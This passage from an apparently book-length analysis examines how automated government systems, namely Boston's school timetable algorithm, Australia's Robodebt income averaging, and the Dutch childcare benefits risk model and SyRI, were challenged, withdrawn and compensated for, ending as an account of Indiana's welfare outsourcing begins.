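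Some parents attacked the algorithm, but attention stayed on people who could reverse the plan. Officials had encouraged the protesters to see the timetable as a mathematical matter. They mentioned 1.8 octodecillion possible arrangements (an octodecillion is 1 followed by 57 zeros) and called it "mathematically impossible" to please everyone at one school. But Ito argued in his article that people should blame the officials who had set the algorithm's goals, and QUEST, a parents' group, asked why algorithms were taking the blame for political decisions.

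### What the old timetable preserved

The district had to do almost nothing to withdraw the plan, because the old timetable was still running and families, teachers and bus drivers had already arranged their lives around it. Chang did not have to hire anybody or find new money, although he gave up the expected savings.

The reversal also restored the inequalities that the plan was meant to address. Boston Public Schools' *New School Bell Times 2018 2019* shows the high school West Roxbury Academy opening at 7:20, as most of the city's high schools did in 2007. Winship Elementary still finished at 4:10. The teachers' union welcomed the reversal but warned that it would be difficult news for schools that finished late and for families who had looked forward to later high school starts.

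The harm to teenagers was probably real. Education Next's *Not So Apolitical, After All* describes research by Jennifer Heissel and Samuel Norris on students in Florida who moved across a time-zone boundary and gained an hour of daylight before school. Test scores rose noticeably, but only for students who had gone through puberty.

Many of the protesters said they supported later high school starts. So did the NAACP and its allies, although these groups also asked the district to consider students who had jobs or looked after younger siblings in the afternoon. But the district could not start high schools later without either taking buses from elementary schools or paying for more buses. After the protest stopped it from taking the buses, nobody made it pay for more. Chang promised to develop a new schedule for later years, but in 2019 the education news site K-12 Dive still described the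 changes as tabled.

The district kept the MIT team's other program, which planned bus routes. Route Fifty (2019), a news site about state and local government, reported that the algorithm now planned all the routes at once and that human route managers adjusted the results. A bus route is much easier to adjust by hand than a citywide timetable, and changing one route affects far fewer families.

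Formal control of the schools did not change. The mayor appointed the School Committee, so parents could not vote out the members who had unanimously approved the plan. Chang left six months after withdrawing the plan. In December 2018 the City Council held a hearing on replacing the committee with an elected one, and a co-founder of a parents' group formed to fight the start times complained that the committee did not seem accountable to families.

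Two of the MIT researchers later helped San Francisco change its start times, with a very different result. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Arthur Delarue now teaches, they gave officials a simple spreadsheet tool that produced a new timetable in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston, so officials could add a constraint, see its effect and try again. The district adopted new times for 2021–22 and saved nearly $5.5 million a year, and a survey a year later suggested that most elementary school parents and staff approved. The district's *School Start and End Times for 2025-26* still lists the same three starting times, 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30.

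Delarue credits the fact that people who know the schools could explore the options themselves. That probably helped, but the people using the tool were officials, so their involvement does not show that parents had more say than in Boston. San Francisco also made the change during the pandemic, when students were learning from home and families' routines were already disrupted. And a new California law required high schools to start no earlier than 8:30, so the district could not have responded to a revolt by restoring its old timetable.

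## Australia's Robodebt scheme, 2015–2026

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme, begun in 2015, in which the Australian government compared tax and benefit records by computer and demanded money from people whose records did not seem to match. Newspapers reported false welfare debts within months of the scheme's full launch, yet the government went on issuing them for almost three more years. Parents in Boston, by contrast, stopped a school timetable in sixteen days, before it had affected any children. Some Robodebt victims will still be waiting for compensation in 2028.

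Two departments shared responsibility for the scheme. Human Services ran it and paid benefits, while Social Services was in charge of welfare policy and entitlement law.

### How averaging created false debts

An Australian's benefit for a fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight. But the tax records showed only what each employer had paid a person over a year, or whatever period the employer had entered. Robodebt's software divided this total evenly across the fortnights in that period, a method known as income averaging.

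Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefits, earning nothing. She reports all of this correctly. Her income for the year is A$26,000, so averaging gives:

A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

On paper she now has earnings of A$1,000 in every fortnight when she was unemployed. To see what debt this creates, take a simplified benefit of A$600 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200. With an income of A$1,000, it would fall by:

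0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$200) = A$400

She therefore seems to have received A$400 too much on 13 occasions, or A$5,200 in total. The scheme could add a 10% penalty and demand A$5,720, even though she owes nothing.

Averaging also understates what she earned while she was working, but this doesn't help her, because she claimed no benefits in those months. If she had earned a steady A$1,000 all year, averaging would have given the right figure. Before Robodebt, officials had occasionally used it for people with steady incomes, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was regular. But many people on benefits have irregular work. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the later public inquiry, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that students are especially exposed to errors because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

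Human Services had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% of them differed, according to *Summary of the report*, the Attorney-General's Department's digest of the inquiry's findings.

### Moving the burden of proof

The government had compared tax and benefit records for years, but staff used the results only as a reason to investigate. They chose about 20,000 files a year with large discrepancies and a strong likelihood of overpayment. An officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to provide detailed pay records. The department could demand money only after these steps.

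Robodebt was supposed to deal with about 867,000 discrepancies from three tax years. It was the main part of a package in the May 2015 budget that ministers expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Checking so many files by hand would have used up much of the savings, so the government planned to keep staff out of the process wherever possible.

The inquiry, a Royal Commission, described the new procedure in an overview that the Tasmanian Times reprinted in *Report* (2023). The department sent people an income figure and told them to explain any discrepancy online. The software averaged the figure and created a debt if they did not reply, could not supply details that the system accepted, or confirmed that the figure was correct. People could therefore receive a false debt after truthfully confirming their annual income, and nobody warned them of this.

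Robodebt created what Victoria Legal Aid calls a reverse onus. Recipients had to show that they did not owe money, instead of the department having to show that they did, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had since gone out of business. Many letters went to old addresses, and about 60% of people in the 2015 pilots did not respond.

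Officials also left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to force people to respond online. By late January 2017, the online system had created debts based on averaged income for 99,404 people, 76% of those it had reviewed.

### The outcry of 2016–17

The department ran a manual version of the scheme from July 2015, released the online system to about 1,000 people in July 2016, and was sending 20,000 notices a week from September. In December and January the media repeatedly reported on people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom first learned of their debts from debt collectors. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organizations, wrote to the responsible minister explaining why averaging gave wrong answers. An online campaign called #NotMyDebt also appealed to the government, and the Royal Commission later listed it among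 the groups that officials had ignored or dismissed.

Some of the department's staff objected too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her managers in early 2016 and emailed the head of the department in January 2017. She knew what a proper investigation involved and could see that the new process did not gather the information needed for one.

The government made some concessions in February 2017. It renamed the program, suspended averaging until August for people whose reviews were still unfinished, and required a member of staff to take part before the system calculated an averaged debt. But the staff member could still apply the same faulty method, so the change did not restore the investigation that officers used to carry out.

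Ministers also attacked their critics. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, used information about individual recipients in the media to discourage complaints, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of power. By July 2017 he knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families saw the scheme as a factor. The department looked into individual deaths but did not review the scheme as a whole.

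Much of the public argument was about an "error rate" of 20%. The department had disclosed that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 led to a debt, and critics treated the other 20% as mistakes. The 20% figure probably understated the problem, because the system had calculated many of the debts by averaging income.

### How officials kept the scheme alive

The law required the department to use a person's actual fortnightly income, and lawyers at Social Services had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply. In February 2015 Human Services told Scott Morrison, the minister for social services, that the scheme would need new legislation. Within weeks the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging. It said that no new legislation was needed and, falsely, that the way the government assessed income would not change.

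The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government agencies, began to examine the scheme in 2017. Social Services then obtained a new legal opinion that supported averaging "as a last resort". It gave the Ombudsman this opinion and withheld the one from 2014. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over both opinions and falsely said that the scheme had changed between the two. His report that April accepted that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers cited it for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. In 2019 he drafted a section questioning the scheme's legality, but removed it after the new head of Human Services assured him that the legal position was not in doubt.

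The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people could challenge their debts, was harder to mislead. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging was unlawful, the first of five such rulings he made that year. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that in 431 cases the tribunal was not satisfied that averaged debts were accurate. The tribunal accepted averaging in another 114 decisions, but the Royal Commission found that it had done so without considering the relevant law.

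Human Services complied with these rulings in each person's case but continued to average everyone else's income. It never appealed Carney's decisions. First-level tribunal decisions were private, but an appeal would have gone to a higher level, where decisions were public. The department could therefore lose repeatedly without other recipients finding out that they might win. Few people reached the tribunal. According to *Automated States* (Bednarz and Zalnieriute, 2023), it corrected only 0.05% of robodebts.

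Carney lost his tribunal post in September 2017, when the government did not renew his appointment. The Royal Commission did not find enough evidence to conclude that this was meant to protect the scheme. Once off the tribunal, he was free to criticize the scheme openly, and in 2018 he published an article that alarmed some officials at Social Services. They asked a law firm, Clayton Utz, for advice. Its draft that August concluded that the law did not permit averaging in this way. The department paid the bill but never asked the firm to finalize the draft, and the government kept raising debts this way for another fifteen months.

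### Why public anger was not enough

Unlike England's exam results, Robodebt letters arrived one at a time over several years, and the debt notices did not explain how the debt was calculated. Even honest recipients could doubt themselves, because irregular wages were often hard to report correctly. Some did not ask former employers for payslips because they were embarrassed to reveal they had been on benefits.

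Politicians added to this embarrassment. In January 2015 Morrison had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the government announced the scheme alongside a crackdown on welfare fraud. Ministers rarely distinguished fraud, which the Royal Commission found to be minuscule, from innocent mistakes. Suspicion of cheating also isolated parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

The Royal Commission wrote in its preface that "anti-welfare rhetoric is easy populism" and that both sides of Australian politics had used it. In this case populism protected an automated system, because ministers presented themselves as defending honest taxpayers against people who took advantage of them. Their rhetoric also encouraged the public to direct its anger about waste and unfairness at the people receiving the letters.

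Voters gave the government little reason to back down on Robodebt. The conservative Coalition promised to expand welfare compliance in its 2016 election campaign and won. It won again in May 2019, after more than two years of bad publicity about the scheme, though neither election was about Robodebt alone.

Stopping would have been easy administratively. Nobody's benefits depended on averaging, and the department could have gone back to checking the most serious discrepancies by hand. It was already hiring many temporary staff because the online system had failed to replace human workers. But the government had no other source for the savings it had counted on to help balance the budget, and no painless way to admit that the debts it had already collected might be unlawful.

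The delay in stopping the scheme probably caused most of the harm. The online system had created averaged debts for about 99,000 people by late January 2017, and the government eventually refunded about 381,000 people. The earlier manual program accounts for some of the difference, but many of those refunded would have avoided an averaged debt if the first wave of protest had succeeded.

### The court cases and the first repayments

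In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, where a ruling would be public and difficult to ignore. The department recalculated her debt within days. After its lawyers advised in March that she had a strong case, it used other evidence to reduce her debt to zero, hoping to end the proceedings before a judge ruled on averaging. The government could afford to cancel one debt to protect hundreds of thousands of others, so this strategy might have worked for a long time if nobody else had sued.

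Deanna Amato challenged her debt in court in June 2019. In September the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without evidence that the person's income had been steady. The advice took five weeks to reach the minister, Stuart Robert. On 19 November he announced that the government would stop creating debts from averaging alone. The government then settled Amato's case, and the court declared that averaged income was not enough to establish her debt.

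A class action on behalf of other recipients began on the day of Robert's announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose a central part of the case, and ministers announced refunds. According to the Royal Commission, the government repaid A$746 million and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal* gives a repayment figure of A$751 million. The refunds covered every debt based even partly on averaging, so officials did not have to work out what each person had really owed.

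The scheme closed on 30 June 2020. The government settled the class action for a further A$112 million that November, on the day the trial was due to start.

The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion. The scheme saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run and dismantle, a net loss of A$565 million before the second settlement.

The Conversation's *Department of Human Services* credits activism, journalism, political scrutiny and legal aid jointly for the remedy. Journalists and campaigners made the harm public and won the concessions of early 2017, but the government kept averaging incomes. Lawsuits ended the practice, although the government gave in before a judge had heard full arguments on whether it was lawful. Government lawyers had advised that the government would lose, and it could not treat a Federal Court judgment as it had treated the tribunal's private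 rulings.

### What the change of government achieved

Labor won the election of May 2022, two years after the scheme had closed, and in August it set up the Royal Commission it had promised. Commissioner Catherine Holmes could require officials to hand over documents and testify. She heard 115 witnesses and reported on 7 July 2023, calling Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

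Her inquiry also led to more money for the victims. The judge who approved the first settlement in 2021 had not known that officials had tried to mislead investigators, according to SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*. The victims' lawyers used the new evidence to appeal in September 2024, and a year later the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026.

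About 125,000 people had registered, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who choose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027, while those who want an individual assessment will have to wait until at least mid-2028. Somebody who received a false debt in 2016 could therefore wait twelve years for full compensation.

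Holding individuals responsible was also slow. In July 2023, the Royal Commission referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which did not begin investigating until April 2025 and published its findings on 11 March 2026. It found that Mark Withnell, a former manager at Human Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials while they prepared the 2015 Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson, a former deputy head of Social Services, had done so by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017.

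Neither will face charges as a result. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that a criminal court could not use their key admissions and that the remaining evidence was too weak.

It cleared the other four, including Morrison, who was later prime minister from 2018 to 2022. The Royal Commission had criticized him for allowing Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the scheme no longer seemed to need legislation. The two findings are compatible, since failing to ask an obvious question is not necessarily corrupt. According to AAP's *Grossly disappointing*, Morrison responded that he had relied on his departments' advice and that it was wrong.

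### What changed in welfare administration

The most important practical change is that employers now report wages to the tax office each time they pay their staff, through a system called Single Touch Payroll. The welfare agency therefore has much less need to guess what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. The Royal Commission still recommended legal advice on whether the agencies were sharing this information lawfully. The government has also replaced the tribunal whose private rulings officials ignored.

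The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. These include publishing important welfare rulings, giving people a clear way to challenge automated decisions, and letting independent experts examine the rules built into the software. The government, which counts 56, accepted all of them, at least in principle. According to the anti-corruption commission, the government has implemented those on preparing budget proposals and cooperating with the Ombudsman.

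Recommendations accepted in principle still have to be made law, and when the anti-corruption findings came out in March 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for legislation on automated decisions, with mandatory transparency, safeguards and oversight (Chaney (2026), in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*). Until such a law exists, another agency could repeat much of the process with different data. A critic quoted in The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026) said that senior officials still stonewalled Parliament and mishandled requests for information.

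Others think that the coercion behind Robodebt has continued since the government stopped using income averaging to calculate debts. Arena's *Social Coercion After Robodebt*, an opinion essay from October 2026, argues that the private companies Australia pays to help unemployed people find jobs have a financial incentive to monitor compliance instead of providing useful help. Claimants risk losing benefits if they don't complete required activities. Around 41% of participants in a points system introduced in 2022 reportedly could not meet or report their monthly targets.

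In May 2026 Labor announced what it called the biggest reform of these services in thirty years, but it kept the private contracts and the compulsory activities. That decision suggests that a government can condemn an unlawful system while keeping the view of welfare recipients that made the system popular. It is not evidence that Robodebt's method has returned, because this is a different program.

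### The tax office's letters in November 2026

By 2026 people could use "Robodebt" as an accusation against other agencies. Australian employers must pay into their workers' retirement savings (superannuation), and they owe the tax office a charge if they pay too little or too late. The tax office had been sending "nudge" letters to employers who appeared to owe this charge. In late October, members of Parliament questioned the office about claims that faulty data matching had produced incorrect letters, as Tse (2026) reported in *ATO faces the music over alleged incorrect SGC data saga*.

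The tax office replied that it does not use AI to make compliance decisions or determine what a taxpayer owes, according to *ATO denies using AI for taxpayer obligations* (Santhebennur, 2026). That does not show whether the letters were accurate. Robodebt harmed people through simple division, and a wrong match between two databases can harm someone with or without AI.

On 12 November the tax office also defended its enforcement, publishing figures that showed employers leave more than A$7 billion of about A$120 billion in superannuation unpaid each year and that it had collected A$2.2 billion in liabilities. Five days later the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, confirmed that the office had paused the letters "as they improve those processes" (Tse, 2026, *ATO claps back at 'Robodebt' allegations*).

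The campaign, which also concerned the office's pursuit of other debts, continued after the pause. One business owner warned that "robo-tax" would not go away, and a convoy of lorries circled Parliament House to publicize small businesses' complaints (Santhebennur, 2026, *Small businesses rally against ATO crackdown*).

The tax office backed down within three weeks of the parliamentary questions, far sooner than Human Services had. Memories of Robodebt may have helped, but it may also have mattered that the complaints came from business owners, who have accountants and a trade press and face little of the stigma attached to welfare. A long pause would most hurt workers whose employers really have failed to pay their superannuation.

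## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

On 15 January 2021 the Dutch cabinet resigned because the tax authority had wrongly treated thousands of parents receiving childcare benefits as fraudsters. None of the protests in England, Boston or Australia had forced a government out. But the prime minister's party won the general election two months later. In late 2026 many parents were still waiting for full compensation, as were some Robodebt victims.

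The benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare, and about 583,000 households received it in 2020. The tax authority's Benefits department paid parents in advance, based on figures they supplied, and checked those figures later. Parents did not have to wait for their money, but a mistake could leave them owing money they had already spent.

### How the risk model worked

From April 2013 to November 2019, Benefits used a risk-classification model to choose which new applications and changes its staff should check by hand. *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, explains the procedure.

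Each month the department's main computer system drafted an award for every applicant. The model compared the drafts with thousands of earlier applications that staff had found to be correct or incorrect. It used several dozen characteristics, such as income, number of children and the distance between home and childcare, and gave most weight to those that best separated correct applications from incorrect ones. It scored each application between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2.

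Staff then checked the highest-scoring applications. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) reported on its investigation of the model in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (July 2020). An employee told its investigators that staff received the 100 riskiest applications each month. The department said that in principle it checked every application scoring above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring of the rest.

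A high score delayed a family's payments. New applicants could wait months for their first payment, while people who had asked for an increase kept getting their old benefit as they waited. An official checked the application against the law and asked for documents if something seemed wrong. If the parent did not send them, or the department did not record them properly, the department could wrongly cut the benefit.

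An official reviewed every case the model selected. This was a weak safeguard because the official saw neither the score nor the reasons for it, and so could not tell the parent what had looked suspicious.

The model's only question about nationality was whether the applicant was Dutch. A "no" raised the score by an amount that depended on the applicant's other characteristics. People with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. Staff included the question in 2013 partly because they thought foreign applicants made more mistakes, and partly because a criminal gang had recently brought people from Bulgaria to claim benefits on a large scale. As the model received more examples of correct applications from foreigners, the question became less useful for predicting errors, and Benefits removed it from the childcare model in October 2018. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that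 using it had been unlawful and discriminatory.

The people with the 1,000 highest risk scores for childcare benefits included disproportionate numbers of single parents, city dwellers, people without Dutch nationality and people with household incomes under €20,000. The Dutch Ministry of Finance said this was partly because poorer families receive the largest benefits, but it could not rule out bias.

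The way the department updated the model may have made this worse. Staff fed the results of their checks back into it, so if they marked an application as incorrect because documents were missing, the model could then have given similar families higher scores. The department also added some randomly selected applications, which would have reduced this effect but not necessarily removed it.

### What the law and officials added

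Amnesty International put the algorithm at the centre of the scandal in its 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*. Among other measures, it demanded a binding ban on using nationality, ethnicity or proxies for them to score people for fraud risk (Koning and Abdul-Aliyeva, *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*).

Amnesty was right that the model discriminated, but the model probably did not select most of the victims. If staff checked 100 childcare applications a month for the whole period, they checked about 8,000, while the government has recognised about 44,000 parents as victims. The comparison is rough because the monthly number varied with the staff available, but the gap is large.

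Some of the best-known cases also predate the self-learning algorithm. The AI Incident Database reproduces an article about Chermaine Leysner, a student with three children under six, who received a bill for more than €100,000 and spent nine years dealing with the consequences. The article also describes the algorithm, but her bill arrived in 2012, the year before the algorithm came into use.

Such bills were large mainly because of how the government applied the law. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves, and if they could not prove they had paid their full share, Benefits could reclaim the entire year's benefit. Suppose childcare cost €10,000, of which the benefit covered €9,000. Parents who could prove they had paid only €900 of their €1,000 share might have to repay the full €9,000, although only €100 was in dispute. Benefits could do this for several years at once,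 so debts in the tens of thousands of euros were common.

The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this all-or-nothing approach for years. In October 2019 it ruled instead that the department could reclaim a proportionate amount. Parliament had not changed the law in between, so a more lenient reading had been possible all along.

Officials then refused the usual repayment plan to parents they decided had acted with intent or gross negligence. They also investigated whole childcare agencies for organized fraud and stopped payments to parents who happened to use them. From 2013 staff ran their own searches on applicants' nationalities, and in two investigations they requested data on every applicant of a particular nationality. These searches involved no self-learning model, but the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens judged this use of nationality discriminatory too. Nextens,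 a Dutch tax news service, reports that the regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

The model still mattered, because it sent poor and foreign families into a procedure where a small mistake could ruin them. Banning only the model would have left the procedure in place.

### How the scandal came out

In 2014 the tax authority's benefits office stopped payments to hundreds of parents who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the agency, took up their cases. Two years later, according to Nextens, the childminding agency discovered that the tax authority kept a spreadsheet of parents' second nationalities. A day-care centre in Almere complained that half its parents had lost their benefit and that almost all of those parents were of foreign origin.

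In July 2017 the tax authority told the data protection authority that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to choose whom to check. The head of Benefits admitted in April 2019 that this was not correct or complete. The National Ombudsman had called the department's methods disproportionately harsh in 2017. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, had also warned that it was treating parents unjustly, but her superiors did not act.

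Journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws made the affair national news starting in 2018. In parliament, Pieter Omtzigt of the Christian Democrats (CDA), a governing party, and Renske Leijten of the opposition Socialist Party kept asking for documents that ministers were slow to provide. A few persistent people did more to expose the scandal than any mass movement, because most victims did not know about each other.

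A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* (Unprecedented Injustice), in December 2020. It found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law and blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and the tax authority. A second inquiry reached a similar verdict in 2024 and warned that such a scandal could happen again.

Both inquiries may have lacked some of the evidence. In spring 2026 the finance ministry rediscovered a "data vault" holding tens of millions of documents about the scandal, according to Nieuws.nl's *Twijfels in Kamer over onderzoek Financiën naar datakluis* (2026). Opposition parties wanted a criminal investigation. The responsible minister refused to report his officials to the police unless it became clear that they had deliberately withheld documents (Nieuws.nl's *Eerenberg* (2026)).

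The model had been out of use for more than a year when the cabinet fell. Benefits stopped running it in November 2019 because the department needed the staff to deal with a growing backlog of objections and complaints. The department closed it permanently in July 2020 because it did not meet privacy law. Parents' complaints helped to stop the model, although no politician decided to withdraw it, but by then it had run for more than six years.

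### The resignation and the election

The cabinet's resignation did little political damage to Prime Minister Mark Rutte. An election was already due on 17 March 2021, and he stayed in office as caretaker. His liberal party, the VVD, won 34 of the 150 seats, one more than before. The four governing parties together rose from 76 seats to 78, and in January 2022 they formed another cabinet under Rutte.

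Some results suggested that voters were punishing politicians for the scandal. The CDA lost four seats under Wopke Hoekstra, the finance minister responsible for the tax authority, while Omtzigt, second on the party's list, received more than 340,000 personal votes. But Leijten's Socialists, who had done as much as anyone to expose the scandal, fell from 14 seats to nine.

The result shows that a scandal can bring down a cabinet without changing who governs. The pandemic dominated the campaign, so people who voted for the governing parties did not necessarily approve of how the state had treated the parents. The victims also had few votes. The 44,000 recognised parents would make up about 0.3% of the electorate, and foreigners, whose nationality had raised their risk scores, cannot vote in Dutch general elections.

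After the election, a photograph of a coalition negotiator's notes showed the words "position Omtzigt, function elsewhere". This suggested that the negotiators had discussed sidelining Omtzigt, the government's most effective critic. Rutte denied having talked about Omtzigt, then said he had forgotten doing so. Parliament censured Rutte but narrowly failed to remove him.

### Pieter Omtzigt's party

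Omtzigt left the CDA in June 2021 and founded New Social Contract (NSC) in August 2023. Three months later it won 20 seats, a remarkable result for a new party and the closest Dutch voters came to rewarding someone for exposing the scandal. But this was not a vote on automation. NSC campaigned for more honest and competent government, secure livelihoods and lower immigration.

NSC was not populist by Müller's test, because Omtzigt did not claim that he alone represented the people. He wanted stronger checks on those in power, including a constitutional court that could strike down laws. But the party needed allies, and in July 2024 it joined a cabinet with the VVD, a farmers' party and Geert Wilders's populist Party for Freedom, which had won the election.

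The coalition soon broke down. Omtzigt left politics in April 2025, Wilders withdrew his party in June, and NSC's ministers resigned in August in a dispute over sanctions against Israel. NSC lost all its seats in the election that October.

It is hard to credit the party with any lasting limit on automated decisions. Other parties held the cabinet post for digital affairs. The coalition promised a constitutional court, which would have required a constitutional amendment, but no such court existed when NSC left parliament. The party contributed most clearly to compensation, by putting Palmen, the lawyer who had warned the tax authority, in charge of the recovery operation in late 2024. She stayed after the party's ministers left and now serves without a party.

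### Compensation for the parents

In December 2020, days after the first inquiry reported, the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim. About 70,000 people have applied. Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of official answers to the lower house, reports 43,753 recognised victims at the end of 2025. About 60% of them received the minimum after a full assessment, and the average payment was about €40,400.

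Parents with larger losses can claim additional compensation. By March 2026 one scheme had produced over 1,700 settlements averaging more than €76,000. The state also paid off private debts for 15,502 parents, at an average of €13,921 each, which suggests how far the damage had spread beyond the original bills.

The operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, and the government expected to need no more than €11.6 billion in total. Just over €1.7 billion of the money spent was compensation under the basic schemes. The rest included additional damages, debt relief, help from municipalities and the cost of running the operation.

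Much of that cost comes from assessing people one by one. Australia could refund every debt based on income averaging, but no single rule could identify the Dutch victims. Those parents had suffered from different combinations of strict law, official suspicion and lost paperwork. The recovery organization grew from 420 full-time posts in January 2021 to 2,320 four years later, but it still missed 14,083 of the 17,937 deadlines that courts set for it to decide cases.

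The compensation scheme also made mistakes in both directions. It rejected 14,805 parents after a quick first check, then later recognised them as victims. Sources close to the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 others, and that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about it. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), this slowed help for the real victims. The ministry replied that nobody could know the number without reassessing every file. It does not plan to reclaim the money, since trying to do so would risk repeating the original scandal.

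Palmen still hopes to finish the financial compensation by the end of 2027, and NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports that municipal support will continue until 2030. The 2027 date looks doubtful. In September 2026 a foundation that settles claims for additional damages was completing about 300 a month but needed to complete at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). By October the operation was expected to miss its target, and Palmen told parliament that a year's delay would cost about €200 million (Dagblad010, *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel*, 2026).

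Some of the harm falls outside these schemes. Child protection services took some victims' children into care, and EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that a promised review of all those files is not going ahead for now. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for harm to an affected parent's children, who had brought the case themselves. A week later, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. If other courts agree, the state may owe money to many more people.

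### How a court stopped SyRI

A separate Dutch system, System Risk Indication (SyRI), ended more quickly. It let government bodies combine their records on people's work, taxes, benefits, housing and debts to flag possible fraud. Officials used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups sued the state, and the country's largest trade union joined them.

On 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had not disclosed the risk model, so the judges could not check how it worked or whether it discriminated. They accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but held that this law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and people's privacy. The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI.

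The campaigners could challenge the law itself, so they did not need to find thousands of victims or win an election. The state's secrecy might have helped it against individual claimants, but it weakened the state's case in court. The state could also give up the system easily, because no one's income depended on it and investigators could continue without it.

But the government could still try again with a different law, and in 2024 parliament approved one that lets certain partnerships of public bodies, some of which include private companies, pool and analyse personal data. Critics called it "Super SyRI". Supporters could answer that it contains more safeguards, but opponents who want to stop it will have to start a new case.

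### The algorithm register and its gaps

After the scandal, the benefits office changed how it chose applications to check. In 2021 it tested a simpler method on 500 claims for rent benefit. Staff set the warning signs themselves, such as a rent that changed three times in quick succession. The official handling each claim knew why the system had selected it and told the applicant. Giving officials and applicants the reason would correct one of the old model's worst faults, although staff could still choose unfair warning signs.

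The government also created a new inspectorate for the tax authority and a method for assessing an algorithm's effects on human rights. In December 2022 it opened a public register where agencies describe the algorithms they use, the data that goes into them and the part people play in the decision. Such a register would have been useful to journalists and lawyers a decade earlier. However, the law did not generally require agencies to register their algorithms, and an agency that failed to notice a problem with its algorithm would probably not describe one.

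The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks government spending and performance, found in October 2024 that only about 5% of the 433 AI systems that central government bodies reported appeared in the public register. The agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. Some were experiments or internal tools, but the public could not use the register to find out which systems were used to make decisions about citizens.

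The student grants agency, whose automation Bovens and Zouridis described, shows why a ban on nationality data would not be enough. From 2012 it used a risk profile to find students who falsely claimed to live away from their parents. The profile was based on students' age, type of education and distance from their parents' home. It contained no information about origin, but it still led inspectors to check students with a migration background far more often. The agency stopped using it in 2023, after journalists reported the pattern, and the following year the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

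## Rebuilding human administration in Indiana, Michigan and Idaho

When a government withdraws an automated welfare system, it still has to decide who should receive help and how much. English ministers could fall back on grades teachers had already submitted, but a welfare agency needs staff to reassess each claim. Indiana moved these decisions back to its local offices soon after losing patience with a contractor. A court found Idaho's budgeting formula unlawful in 2016, and the state was still looking for a replacement ten years later.

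### Indiana's call centres

Mitch Daniels, then Indiana's governor, called his state's welfare system the worst in America and complained of errors, fraud and very poor service. In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM, which led a group of companies. People would apply online or by telephone instead of meeting a local caseworker, and central offices would process applications from the whole state. *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016), Justice David's opinion for the state's supreme court, describes how the project went wrong.

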